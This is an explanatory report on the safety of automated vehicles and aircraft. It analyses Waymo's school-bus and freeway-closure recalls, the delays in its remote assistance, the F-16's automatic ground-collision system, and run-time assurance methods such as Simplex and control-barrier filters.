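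Waymo and the district also ran a four-hour test in a car park, using two Waymo cars and seven school buses from different manufacturers supplied by the district, according to a trade-press report reproduced by the Oregon Legislature. Waymo's cars then committed two or three more violations on the road. Koopman's *The Waymo School Bus Problem* quotes and criticises a Waymo statement that describes working with the district to collect data on "various light patterns and conditions". Such data would help the cars recognise the signals, but a car park has little of the surrounding traffic that might lead a car's software to classify the car as blocking other road users.

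### How remote assistance works

In January 2026 a Waymo car passed a school bus after asking a remote assistant for help. These assistants advise the cars but do not watch them continuously. According to Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024), when a car can't interpret something with enough confidence, it sends an assistant a question and a view of the scene. It keeps observing while it waits, and may resolve the doubt without the answer. The software treats the answer as additional information, which it can use or reject.

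The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that about 70 assistants are on duty at any time, at centres in Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines. A separate team in the United States handles crashes and other incidents, and only that team can move a stopped car. If all of the roughly 3,000 cars in the fleet were out at once, 70 assistants could give each car at most 84 seconds of attention an hour, so requests for help have to be rare or quick. Waymo wrote in a letter, quoted in *Waymo denies using remote drivers after Senate testimony goes viral*, that these exchanges "typically last only seconds". Waits can be longer when many cars request help at once, as happened during the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, which Waymo described in a filing to the CPUC, California's utilities regulator.

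In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about remote assistance. All seven refused to disclose how often their cars send requests for help, but most gave some figure for connection delay. His office published the answers in *Remote Back Seat Operators*. The delays below are one-way, in milliseconds, and a dash marks a figure missing from that report.

| Company | Average | Worst case |
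|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 | 500 |
| Waymo, assistants in the US | 150 | – |
| Waymo, assistants abroad | 250 | – |
| Nuro | 200 | – |
| Motional, car to assistant | 300 | – |
| Motional, assistant to car | 80 | – |
| Zoox | – | 333 |
| Aurora and Tesla | – | – |

Waymo's *Advice not control* describes the company's two figures as medians. With an assistant abroad, the picture on the screen is a quarter of a second old, and the answer takes another quarter of a second to return. A car at 30 km/h travels about 4 metres in that half-second, which would seriously handicap someone trying to brake it remotely. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that no research has established a limit for remote advice. If the car is stationary, half a second is short compared with the time a person needs to look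 at the scene and decide. Tesla departs from the general practice by letting its remote staff drive a car at up to 10 mph. Several companies told the senator that if the connection fails or becomes too slow, their cars are often designed to seek a minimal risk condition, typically by pulling over.

### The wrong answer on 12 January 2026

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of the event. At about 7:55 a.m., in daylight and clear weather, a school bus heading west on East Oltorf Street in Austin stopped to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. An unoccupied Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three other cars then overtook the bus in the lane beside it.

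The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" After another car had gone by, an assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car set off and passed the bus while the stop arms were still out, and a car behind it followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and none hit anybody.

The answer was wrong, and the known facts suggest a mistaken judgement rather than a slow connection. The assistant was in the United States, where Waymo's median delay is about 150 milliseconds. A delay that short would matter only if the bus had turned on its signals just before the assistant looked. Markey's office asks whether a slow connection gave the assistant outdated information, but no source establishes that delay played a part. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause or explained what the assistant could see.

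All seven companies told the senator that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. This is plausible when the car has good evidence of its own. For example, it can refuse an assistant's instruction to go if a pedestrian is standing in front of it. But a car asks whether a bus has active signals because its own evidence is unclear, so it has little basis for rejecting the answer. There was also no obstacle in the car's path as it drove past the bus, so its collision avoidance had nothing to react to.

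Waymo describes remote assistance as advice, which is accurate for steering and braking. But Koopman, in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, maintains that the assistants are drivers "in a very real sense", and the Austin event gives him some support. The car had already stopped, safely and lawfully, and it moved off after a one-word reply from an assistant in Michigan. Waiting until the bus's stop arms folded in would have delayed it by perhaps a minute. Wrongly passing a school bus is more dangerous than waiting unnecessarily, so engineers could make that mistake harder to commit, for instance by requiring a second assistant to agree before a car passes anything that looks like a school bus.

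How much that would help depends on how often assistants err. Suppose they get such questions right 99 times in 100, and the fleet asks 1,000 of them in front of loading buses in a school year. Ten cars would drive past. If a second person judged independently, the expected number would fall to one in ten years, though two people looking at the same poor image would not be independent. These numbers are invented, and outsiders cannot replace them with real ones because the companies refuse to disclose how often their cars ask for help. Forty days before the event, NHTSA had asked Waymo about the assistants' role and the criteria for passing a stopped bus.

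### Incidents after the repair

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006 into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. A recall query examines whether an earlier repair was adequate, and it can lead the agency to demand a new or wider recall. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) quotes the agency's finding that "a majority" of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished installing the repair. NHTSA will also look for the causes of these later incidents. It has kept the total number confidential.

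A majority does not mean that the repair made no difference. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before Waymo finished replacing it, and the repaired cars had nearly a year on the road before the query opened. Even allowing for school holidays, most of the incidents could fall after the repair if the weekly number had dropped by two-thirds. The later incidents may not share a cause either. Some may involve the old conflict between priorities, some a failure to see the signals, and at least one involved a wrong answer from an assistant. A correction aimed at the first of these would leave the others untouched. (Waymo's recalls over closed freeways in 2026 also had to deal with a hazard that returned after a repair.)

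Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" around school buses and had received no citations since March. If that is right, it is fairly strong evidence of progress. Schools were in session for roughly 20 weeks between the end of March and early November, and at the previous autumn's pace the cars would have received more than 30 citations in that time. Luck can't explain a drop that large, provided that the buses' cameras and the police were reporting as before. But a car is cited only if someone catches it, and the first known event, in September 2025, did not lead to a citation. NTSB had issued no final report by November 2026. Koopman expected the report to take 12 to 24 months, which would put it in 2027 or early 2028.

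## Waymo and closed freeways: a hazard that returned after the repair

Six times in April 2026, a driverless Waymo car in Phoenix, Arizona, drove past signs closing a freeway ramp and into road works, once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. Waymo's safety committee began reviewing the events on 20 April and restricted freeway driving until the company had made changes that included better awareness of freeway closures. Waymo called these changes "operational mitigations" in its recall notice, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

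On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking off a neighbouring lane and entered lanes where construction was under way. The next day Waymo stopped freeway driving in every city. Its safety board asked for more information on 1 June and decided on a recall on 8 June. The company began installing new software on 16 June, began returning to freeways on 25 June, and had updated every car capable of driverless operation by 29 June. The recall covered 3,871 vehicles.

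The hazard had therefore come back once before the recall. The April measures may have dealt mainly with closed ramps, and so done little for a car already on the freeway that came upon a row of cones.

### Not seeing the closure, or seeing it and going in

Waymo wrote in the recall report that the car might fail to recognise the construction zone "and/or" give too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. It mentioned only the recognition failure for Phoenix but gave both causes for the Bay Area.

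Waymo did not name the other hazards. One possibility is that a car doing 65 mph finds its lane narrowing and other cars merging into the space ahead. Braking hard could cause a rear-end collision, while the lane beyond the cones is empty. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* includes a passenger's account consistent with this scenario. Elliot Slade, who was riding from San Mateo to San Francisco in May, described lanes merging, one lane gone and cars "all over the place". He said the Waymo then sped up past construction signs and flashing lights, and police chased it. One frightened passenger's recollection cannot establish why the software drove that way.

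A simplified planner shows how the two causes interact. Suppose the car puts the probability that the empty lane is closed at *q*. Entering a closed lane has an expected harm *C*, and staying out, by braking hard in traffic, has an expected harm *B*. The car stays out only if

*qC* > *B*

If the engineers have set *C* at five times *B*, the car enters whenever it estimates the probability of a closure at less than 20%. A car that has partly detected the cones and estimates 15% still enters, because of the ratio of *C* to *B*. Raising *C* to 20 times *B* lowers the threshold to 5% and keeps that car out. But a car that has missed the cones altogether and estimates 2% still enters, and only better recognition will stop it.

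Changing the priorities also makes the car brake unnecessarily. If its estimates are accurate, the lane is open nine times out of ten when it estimates a 10% chance of a closure, and the car now brakes hard in fast traffic each of those times. Better recognition reduces the unnecessary braking because it leaves fewer doubtful cases. These numbers are invented and Waymo's planner is certainly more complicated, but the example shows why engineers would want to repair both faults together, and why it may be hard to tell from a recording which fault sent a particular car through the cones.

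The priority fault resembles the one behind the school bus violations, but Waymo blamed no particular software release for the freeway events.

### What Waymo changed in June

In its first recall report, which NHTSA dates to 17 June, Waymo promised only software improvements and "additional operational protocols". In the amended report of 2 July, it added that the new software recognises construction zones better and ranks them above other freeway hazards. These changes directly address the two stated causes.

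The software also slows the car when it detects a possible construction zone, even if it has not confirmed one. With the braking values from the European regulation in the first section, a car needs about 78 metres to stop from 65 mph and about 24 metres from 35 mph, so a car that has slowed can deal with a worker or a parked truck that it notices late. Waymo did not state the speeds it uses. But the car will not slow down if its sensors detect no sign of a closure.

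Not all of the operational changes have that weakness. Waymo said it could now better identify pre-planned construction zones and reduce the chance of a car entering them. If a highway department announces that a ramp will close at 10 p.m., the company can route its cars elsewhere even if they can't read the sign. Unlike a second camera, this information is independent of the car's sensors. But it is incomplete, because crews may start early or close a different lane from the one they announced, and crashes cause unplanned closures.

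Waymo also made more remote assistance available for a car that has entered a construction zone. An assistant can help the car find a way out once it has slowed or stopped among the machinery, but this help comes too late to prevent it from entering.

According to the amended report, another change would improve the car's response to emergency vehicles when it detected that it might be in a construction zone. Police also control traffic on stretches of freeway without road works, which the wording does not cover.

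### Eleven more events in the autumn

Waymo cars entered closed freeway lanes eight times between 1 October and 6 November and three more times on 9 November, according to the recall documents cited in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from these events.

The last three are probably the ones that the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues the state's permits for driverless cars, reported. It said three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), published on 17 November, puts that incident in the previous week, which agrees with the date in the recall documents, but Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* puts it on 5 November.

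A day after the Burlingame incident, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 in San Francisco tried to get past a traffic break, in which highway patrol cars hold back the traffic behind them. Rivers reports that the car went briefly onto the shoulder before police blocked it. Video shows an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down. A traffic break may have no cones or signs, so a driver has to understand that the patrol car is deliberately holding traffic back rather than just driving slowly.

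On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on any California freeway. It called the freeway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety" and said the incidents had occurred despite the corrective actions taken after 18 May (*DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*, 2026). By 17 November Waymo had also stopped driverless freeway trips in its other freeway markets, Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the order does not apply.

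Waymo filed two new recalls on 19 November. The one for closed freeway lanes, numbered 26E086, had no final remedy as of 30 November, so for now Waymo is keeping the cars off freeways. The other concerns intersections where a person directs the traffic. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that this second recall followed a collision in which a Waymo car obeyed an officer's directions until something temporarily obstructed the officer. Waymo finished installing the repair for this problem on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

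The November recalls very likely cover 4,488 vehicles, the figure Rivers gives, which includes both the fifth and sixth generations of Waymo's driving system. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* mentions a report of 3,871, but that is the figure from June, when the recall covered only fifth-generation cars capable of driverless freeway trips.

### Did the June repair work?

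Waymo listed 13 events over 38 days in the spring and 11 over 40 days in the autumn. The counts are similar, but the cars may have driven many more freeway miles per event in the autumn, because the fleet was larger and Waymo had restricted freeway driving during part of the spring. Without the mileage, nobody outside the company can work out whether the repair lowered the rate. The spring list is also incomplete, since Waymo's committee acted in May on "these and other events".

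The events came in clusters, which affects how much driving is needed to show that a repair worked. All Waymo cars of a given type run much the same software, and several may meet the same closure in one night. If one car misreads it, the next probably will too. The seven cars that entered on 18 May are therefore weaker evidence of how often the fault occurs than seven separate failures would be, so it is safer to count dates than cars. In the spring, events occurred on three dates in 38 days, or about once every 13 days. By the failure-free rule in the second section, Waymo would have needed about 38 days of similar freeway driving without an event to be 95% confident that dates with events had become less frequent at all.

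Waymo began returning to freeways nine days after it started installing the software. The return was not necessarily reckless, because engineers can test quickly with staged closures and simulation, and they had the recordings from the spring to replay. But the resumed service was the first good statistical test of the repair on real roads.

The cars may have passed that test. The autumn events listed in the recall documents begin on 1 October, 14 weeks after the first cars returned. If there were none before that, the event-free period was more than twice as long as the rule requires. It would still be long enough if the service resumed only in late July, the date given in the Los Angeles account of the DMV's order. From 1 October, there were 11 events in under six weeks. The rule applies only if the rate is constant, and several things could have raised it in October, including more night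 work, a new kind of closure or a later software release. The repair may also have worked well for the layouts Waymo had seen in the spring but poorly for others.

### Were closed lanes a surprise?

Road works are among the most predictable hazards on a freeway. Waymo itself described the Phoenix zones as pre-planned, with signs at the ramps. It was also clear that a car should not drive through the cones. This hazard could therefore have been known before operation.

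The claim is more reasonable about the details. Cones may stand far enough apart to leave a car-sized gap, arrows may point to a lane that has since closed, and other drivers may merge late or stop. The planner's response depends on how it weighs these hazards against one another, and a reviewer cannot predict it from a requirement to stay out of closed lanes. Waymo had been carrying passengers on freeways since November 2025, about five months before the first event in the recall report. Its cars must have met many closures in that time, which suggests that the failure required a fairly unusual combination of conditions.

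Even so, a combination that is hard to find before release may still be possible to find. Engineers can put out cones at many different spacings on a closed track, and they can simulate the merging traffic. They can also learn from operation on real freeways with a trained person at the wheel, as Waymo was still doing in November after it had withdrawn its driverless cars.

By the autumn Waymo had less excuse. It had at least 13 recorded examples, knew two causes, and had told the regulator that it had dealt with both. But it apparently could not establish how far the repair would carry over to closures unlike those 13. This is Koopman's difficulty with rare surprises, even though everybody already knew about this type of hazard.

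### Keeping the cars off freeways

Waymo's quickest defence was to shrink the operating domain to exclude freeways, which it did in May within a day of the events, compared with 56 days for the school bus repair. A car that stays off freeways cannot enter a closed freeway lane, so the restriction works completely while it lasts. NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), a letter acknowledging the June recall, lists the restriction as the interim measure until the software was ready.

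Suspending freeway service is fast only once someone decides to do it. The safety committee began its review nine days after the first Phoenix event, and by then there had been five more. In the autumn, Waymo kept driving on freeways while its cars entered closed lanes eight times in just over five weeks. It stopped in California after three further events and an order from the state. According to Potter, Waymo described the episodes as "largely isolated incidents". They may have looked isolated when taken one at a time, and the company must also have been reluctant to withdraw a service it had already withdrawn once that year.

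A smaller restriction could take effect within minutes. When one car ends up among cones, the operator can close that stretch of road to the whole fleet. If the seven cars on 18 May reached the same closure one after another, this would have protected most of them. It would not have protected the first car, and it works only if that car detects a problem or a person watching its data notices one.

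A flood on 20 April 2026 led Waymo to restrict the operating domain even faster. An unoccupied car on a 40 mph road detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down, and drove in. The car had at least partly recognized the hazard, but slowing down was not enough. Waymo's recall notice, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (NHTSA, 2026), covers 3,791 vehicles that may slow but not stop for a flooded lane. On the day of the incident, Waymo changed its maps and weather controls to keep cars away from faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. It had no permanent repair when it filed the recall in May, and in a letter that month NHTSA (2026) marked the recall "Remedy Not Supplied" and demanded an amended report. Unlike the freeway ban, which covers fixed locations, this restriction depends on forecasts, so a car could still encounter a sudden flood in an unexpected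 place.

Both restrictions reduce service. Riders whose routes would normally use a freeway face longer trips, and TechCrunch's *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 robotaxis* (2026) reports that Waymo has at times suspended service in severe weather. The freeway ban is very broad for the hazard it addresses, since most stretches of freeway have no closed lanes at any given moment. A narrower rule that kept cars away only from known closures would reduce service much less, but it would depend on the closure information that had already proved insufficient.

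Keeping Waymo's cars off freeways means longer trips on city streets, where pedestrians and cross traffic add risks that freeways don't have. This is probably not a strong objection to the restriction, because Waymo's good injury record comes from comparisons that exclude freeways. The evidence for the cars' safety is therefore best on city streets.

Cars kept off freeways also gather no driverless experience there. Before they can return in California, Waymo must give the DMV evidence that they can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations within their operating domain. That evidence will have to come from simulation, staged closures and test drives with a specialist at the wheel. Much the same kinds of evidence were available in June. To be more convincing this time, the tests would have to include closures that Waymo's engineers did not design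 the repair around, preferably chosen by someone outside the company.

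## The F-16 ground-collision system: a monitor that takes control

The US Air Force's F-16 has a run-time monitor, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which takes control from the pilot when the aircraft is diving towards the ground, pulls it out of the dive and then gives control back. The system acts without the pilot because the pilot may be unconscious and there are only seconds to respond, whereas Waymo needed about a day to take its cars off freeways in May 2026.

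On 5 May 2016 a student pilot was practising air combat over Arizona with an instructor in a second F-16. A turn at nearly 9 g and over 400 knots (460 mph) drained blood from his brain, and he passed out. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the turn became a dive, and the aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor radioed him to recover as the aircraft passed 12,500 feet, repeated the order at 11,000 and yelled it at 9,000. An automatic voice in the cockpit called "altitude, altitude" just above 11,000 feet and "pull up" at around 8,000. At about the time of the instructor's third call, the ground-collision system, Auto GCAS, rolled the wings level and pulled up. The aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground, about three seconds from impact at its average rate of descent.

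Thuloweit recounts in *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* that the student woke to the word "recover", was confused for a second and then saw the ground coming. He started to pull up at once, but the automatic recovery had already begun.

The instructor and the voice warning system had both detected the danger, but they could only warn a pilot who had blacked out and couldn't hear them. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Looking to Add AGCAS to Super Hornets and Growlers* (2025) reports that this kind of blackout lasts 12 seconds on average, and recovery takes another 15. An aircraft descending at 900 feet a second loses nearly 11,000 feet in those 12 seconds.

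### The last safe moment

While the pilot flies normally, Auto GCAS keeps repeating the same calculation:

1. It takes the aircraft's position, speed and attitude from the navigation system.
2. It predicts the path the aircraft would follow if the automatic recovery began now.
3. It builds a profile of the ground ahead from a stored elevation map and adds a safety buffer.
4. If the predicted path clears the profile, it does nothing. When the path touches the profile, the autopilot rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 g.
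5. When the aircraft is certain to clear the ground, the autopilot releases the controls.

Auto GCAS predicts the path the aircraft would follow in a recovery. Fighter pilots dive at the ground on purpose, so a system that instead extended the current course would intervene in every such dive. Auto GCAS can delay intervening as long as a recovery would still work.

A fixed trigger height would not do the same job. If the aircraft holds its speed *v* while it pulls 5 g out of a dive at angle *γ*, the height it loses is

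(*v*²/*g*) × ln[(5 − cos *γ*)/4]

At 400 knots in a 60-degree dive, this comes to about 510 metres (1,700 feet), and at 600 knots it is more than twice as much. An aircraft that is upside down must roll first, and at 400 knots it descends another 180 metres for every second it spends rolling. The F-22 has a simpler version of the system, in which the pilot sets a minimum altitude, according to Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet*.

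The designers also had to decide how late an automatic recovery should start so that pilots would not find it a nuisance. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds, dive angles and bank angles, and started a recovery when they were no longer comfortable waiting. They then rated the timing and their own anxiety. From these results, the designers set the limit at 1.5 seconds before the moment when a recovery started then would just scrape the ground. According to Hobbs and colleagues, an automatic recovery that starts later than this limit does not count as a nuisance, because a pilot who was aware of the danger would already have acted.

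Auto GCAS does not need to detect whether the pilot is conscious, because a pilot who has not reacted by the time it takes over is probably unaware of the ground, whatever the reason. The student in Arizona had blacked out. In June 2020, an F-22 pilot in Alaska became disoriented in cloud and ended up diving upside down at about 600 mph. In March 2021, another lost sight of an opponent in a practice dogfight and accelerated towards the Pacific while looking for it. The same kind of monitor responded in all three cases, which supports the first section's argument that a monitor need not identify the cause of a danger.

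The F-16 system lets the pilot act first and takes control only if the pilot has not avoided the ground in time. An automated car that asks its driver to take over reverses this order, so the driver, who reacts more slowly than the car, has to act in whatever time remains.

### Why preventing collisions comes third

Auto GCAS had three design priorities, in this order: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. Hobbs and colleagues report that this order was critical to pilots' acceptance of the system, though they acknowledge that it may look wrong for a collision-avoidance system.

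To avoid doing harm, the system will not start a recovery during aerial refuelling, when the aircraft is flying too slowly, or when its nose is pitched too far above the oncoming air. It also stays inactive if a subsystem it relies on has failed, because a navigation fault, for example, could make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull towards the ground. The pilot can interrupt any recovery or start one manually.

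The system does not activate during landings, to avoid interfering. Pilots can choose between a normal setting and a minimum one, which shrinks the safety buffer for low flying and gives less protection. They can also turn the system off, which made them trust it more.

During development, one pilot said that a single false "fly-up", meaning an automatic recovery with no collision imminent, would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. False alarms easily outnumber real ones when the danger is rare. Suppose 600 aircraft each fly 200 hours a year, and the system produces one false fly-up every 10,000 hours. The fleet would have 12 false fly-ups a year, whereas the system has actually saved an average of between one and two F-16s a year, so pilots would learn to regard it as a nuisance.

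Because of this order of priorities, Auto GCAS will not try to prevent some crashes. When it does nothing, though, the F-16 is no less safe than it was without the system, because it still has a pilot, who is nearly always conscious. A driverless car has nobody to take over if its monitor shuts down, so its designers cannot copy this part of the F-16's design without adding another fallback.

Testing the system was feasible partly because it is rarely needed. Air Combat Command, the part of the Air Force that runs its fighter units, reports 1,670 automatic fly-ups over 103 test flights without a failure. By the failure-free rule, this gives 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 550 fly-ups would fail in similar conditions. That limit is far above one in a billion, but the system only has to work on the few occasions when a pilot is about to hit the ground. Multiplying the probability of such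 an occasion by the probability that the system fails is also more reasonable than the same calculation for a car whose controller and monitor share a detector, since a pilot's blackout and an error in a terrain map have little in common.

Those fly-ups provide little evidence about false alarms, which need separate tests. Aviation Week's *Boeing F/A-18 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Makes Strides* (2025) describes trials of a similar system that the US Navy and Marine Corps have developed for their older F/A-18s. One squadron flew 32 flights to test dives and recoveries, and another flew 16 over flat desert and mountains to check for false activations.

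### Fifteen aircraft, or thirteen

The most recent official total dates from April 2022, when the Air Force Safety Center credited the system with saving 12 F-16s and three F-22s, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Credits AGCAS For Saving F-22s And Their Pilots* (2022). The Aviationist repeated the same figures in November 2025. Two undated pages give slightly different counts. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* lists 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved since September 2014, and Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* lists 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. If Lockheed's 12 F-16s are the same ones the Safety Center counted, the total is 15 aircraft and 16 pilots.

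Lockheed, which developed the system with the laboratory and NASA, accepts only one of the three F-22 cases, the one in Alaska. In the earliest case, over the Gulf of Mexico in December 2016, Auto GCAS never took control. A disoriented pilot was descending at 9,400 feet a minute when an alert sounded at 1,540 feet, and the pilot recovered by hand at 1,430. The Safety Center counts this as a save because, without the alert, the pilot would probably have descended below the 1,000-foot floor or hit the water. Popular Science reports that Lockheed based its figure on an internal Defense Department analysis and lacked the onboard data to examine the F-22 events the way it examines F-16 events.

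Counting an incident as a save requires judging what would have happened without the system. This is easier when the pilot was unconscious in a steep dive than when the pilot responded to a warning, but even blackouts can be uncertain. Popular Science reports that in two cases over Nevada in 2020, the pilots regained consciousness during the automatic pull-up and helped with the recovery. They might have woken in time anyway, but they would have had very little room, since the system engaged at about 2,600 feet above the ground in one case and 4,000 feet in the other.

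A count of saves also cannot show what share of crashes the system prevents, because that requires knowing how many equipped aircraft still hit the ground. The laboratory's 98% figure describes what the system can do. The laboratory has a strong case for trying to prevent these crashes, since flying a working aircraft into the ground accounts for 75% of F-16 fatalities.

The Navy's experience suggests that warnings alone were not enough. Its newer F/A-18s, the Super Hornets, already had a system that warned pilots about terrain and gave them instructions for avoiding it. The Navy still wrote in budget documents that Auto GCAS could have prevented several fatal F/A-18 crashes over two decades. In September 2026, Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS* reported that installation on the Super Hornets and the related Growlers was about to begin.

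### Main controller, monitor and fallback

Auto GCAS has the same three parts as most run-time assurance systems: a main controller, a monitor and a fallback. On the F-16 the main controller is a human pilot, but in other systems it can be a neural network or any other complicated software. *Run Time Assurance as an Alternate Concept to Contemporary Development Assurance Processes* (Peterson, DeVore and colleagues, 2020) studies this arrangement for NASA and the US aviation regulator, the FAA, using the example of an electric aircraft that takes off vertically. The monitor switches from highly automated software to simpler software when the aircraft is about to break a safety requirement.

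*SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) uses a drone to show why a main controller may need a monitor. The drone had to fly repeatedly round four points using a third-party autopilot optimised for speed. The autopilot worked for most of the flight, but on fast turns it sometimes overshot and followed paths that ran into obstacles. A slower controller that the engineers can verify would avoid this, but using it all the time would make the drone slower throughout the flight. A monitor lets the drone use the fast controller whenever it is safe and switch to the slow one when it isn't.

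The monitor and fallback are additional components that can fail or be attacked. Hobbs and colleagues advise against run-time assurance when a simple controller could do the whole job, or when engineers can exhaustively verify the main controller.

### States from which a car can still stop

The monitor needs an exact definition of "about to lose safety". A machine's state is a list of numbers, such as position and speed, that describes its condition at one moment. The constraint set contains every state in which the machine is not breaking a safety rule. The safe set is the part of the constraint set from which the machine can keep obeying the rule.

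Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving towards it at 100 mph. The car is in the constraint set because it has not hit the wall, but it is outside the safe set because no brakes could stop it in time. A monitor that checked only for contact with the wall would report nothing wrong until the crash.

For a car at speed *v* with braking *a* and a delay *τ* before the brakes act, the safe set consists of all states in which the distance *d* to the obstacle satisfies

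*d* ≥ *v*²/(2*a*) + *vτ*

At 30 m/s (67 mph) with 8 m/s² of braking, the car needs about 56 metres to stop if braking starts without delay. A computer that takes 0.1 seconds to react adds 3 metres, and a person who takes 1.5 seconds adds 45. The last column below shows the highest speed at which the car can stop within 60 metres of clear road.

| Delay before braking | Distance needed at 30 m/s | Highest safe speed with 60 m clear |
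|---|---|---|
| None | 56 m | 31 m/s |
| 0.1 s (computer) | 59 m | 30 m/s |
| 1.5 s (person) | 101 m | 21 m/s |

The safe set therefore shrinks as the response gets slower. A car travelling at 30 m/s, 59 metres from a wall, is just inside the set if a computer applies the brakes. If a person has to brake, the car is far outside the set and would hit the wall at about 26 m/s. The 1.5-second figure is not cautious, because someone who has stopped watching the road may need much longer.

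What makes the set useful is forward invariance. A set of states is forward invariant under a given controller if a machine that starts inside it stays inside it for all later time:

*x*(*t*₀) ∈ *S* implies *x*(*t*) ∈ *S* for every *t* ≥ *t*₀

where *x* is the state and *S* the set. The car shows how this works. Once it is braking fully at the edge of the safe set, the distance to the wall falls, but the distance it needs to stop falls by exactly the same amount. The car remains at the edge until it comes to rest. The constraint set has no such property, because a car can be clear of the wall now and unable to avoid it.

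The safe set depends on the fallback, so a more capable fallback enlarges it. On the F-16, pulling harder than 5 g would let the system take control later, but might cause the kind of blackout the system is meant to protect against.

### Switching to the fallback

The Simplex architecture is the simplest way to keep a machine in its safe set. At each check, the monitor predicts the state that the main controller's next command would produce. If that state is in the safe set, the command goes through unchanged; otherwise, the fallback takes over completely.

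For a car approaching a wall, engineers can calculate the safe set in advance and store it as a formula. For machines with many interacting variables, this is often impossible, or the resulting set is so cautious that the fallback would keep interrupting. The monitor can instead simulate the fallback from the predicted state and check that it breaks no rule on the way and ends in a state the machine can maintain indefinitely. A parked car is in such a state, as is an aeroplane circling in clear airspace. Auto GCAS also works by prediction, with a single recovery manoeuvre that its engineers verified beforehand. The disadvantage is that predictions become less accurate the further ahead they extend.

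The monitor can even use a fallback that nobody has verified, such as a complicated planner that proposes a new escape route every second, if the monitor checks each route before accepting it. If a route is unsafe or the planner crashes, the machine can still follow the last route that passed, provided it has done nothing since to make that route unusable.

The system also needs a rule for when to hand control back. If the main controller regains control as soon as the machine is back inside the safe set, it may push the machine straight out again, and the two controllers will alternate rapidly. Auto GCAS avoids this by continuing its recovery until the aircraft is clear of the ground. Desai and colleagues define a smaller "safer" region inside the safe set, and the drone's main controller regains control only there.

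The monitor must also finish its check on time. In *Safety Enforcement for the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, de Niza, Andersson and Moreno flew a small drone in a laboratory with a virtual fence around it. A person steered with a game controller, standing in for unpredictable software, and a monitor replaced any command that would take the drone over the fence. The monitor used a general-purpose logic solver, and the researchers could not guarantee how long it would take to produce an answer. They added a second, very simple safeguard that made the drone hover if no answer had arrived just before the deadline. This safeguard was needed during the experiments, and it kept the drone inside the fence. Designers must also decide whether to discard a late answer, because the software calculated it from an old position.

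### Making the smallest safe change

Simplex passes the command through unchanged until the last moment and then replaces it entirely. For a car, this might mean no braking followed by full braking. A filter can instead change the command gradually, and only as much as safety requires.

The engineers first choose a function *h* of the state that is positive inside the safe set, zero at its edge and negative outside. They also need a model of how the machine moves, *ẋ* = *f*(*x*) + *g*(*x*)*u*, where *u* is the command. At every step, the filter looks for the command *u* that minimises

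‖*u* − *u*_main‖²

where *u*_main is what the main controller asked for, subject to

∇*h*(*x*) · [*f*(*x*) + *g*(*x*)*u*] + *α*(*h*(*x*)) ≥ 0

The second line is the control-barrier condition. Its first term is the rate at which *h* changes under the command *u*. The function *α* is zero when *h* is zero and increases as *h* does, so the condition allows *h* to fall quickly when the machine is deep inside the safe set, more slowly near the edge, and not at all at the edge.

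For the car, ignoring delays, *h* can be the spare distance, meaning the distance to the wall minus the distance needed to stop:

*h* = *d* − *v*²/16

Here *u* is the acceleration, negative for braking. If *α*(*h*) is *kh*, with *k* a constant that the engineers choose, the condition reduces to

*u* ≤ 8*kh*/*v* − 8

Suppose *k* is 1 per second and the car is travelling at 30 m/s. With 30 metres to spare, the filter prevents the car from speeding up. With 15 metres to spare, the car must brake at 4 m/s², and with none it must brake at the full 8 m/s². If the main controller is already braking harder than this, the filter changes nothing. If *k* is 4, the filter imposes the same limits at a quarter of the spare distance, so it intervenes later and more abruptly.

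The filter can work only if, everywhere in the safe set, at least one available command satisfies the condition. For the car, full braking always does. Finding a suitable *h* is much harder for a machine with many moving parts, and Hobbs and colleagues call finding a large enough safe set the main difficulty of the method.

The filter's smooth corrections are attractive for passengers and reduce brake wear, but they are less clearly better for a pilot. Pilots trusted Auto GCAS partly because it rolls level and pulls up, the same recovery they learned in training. The filter might disturb the flight less by making a different small correction each time, but pilots might find those corrections harder to understand.

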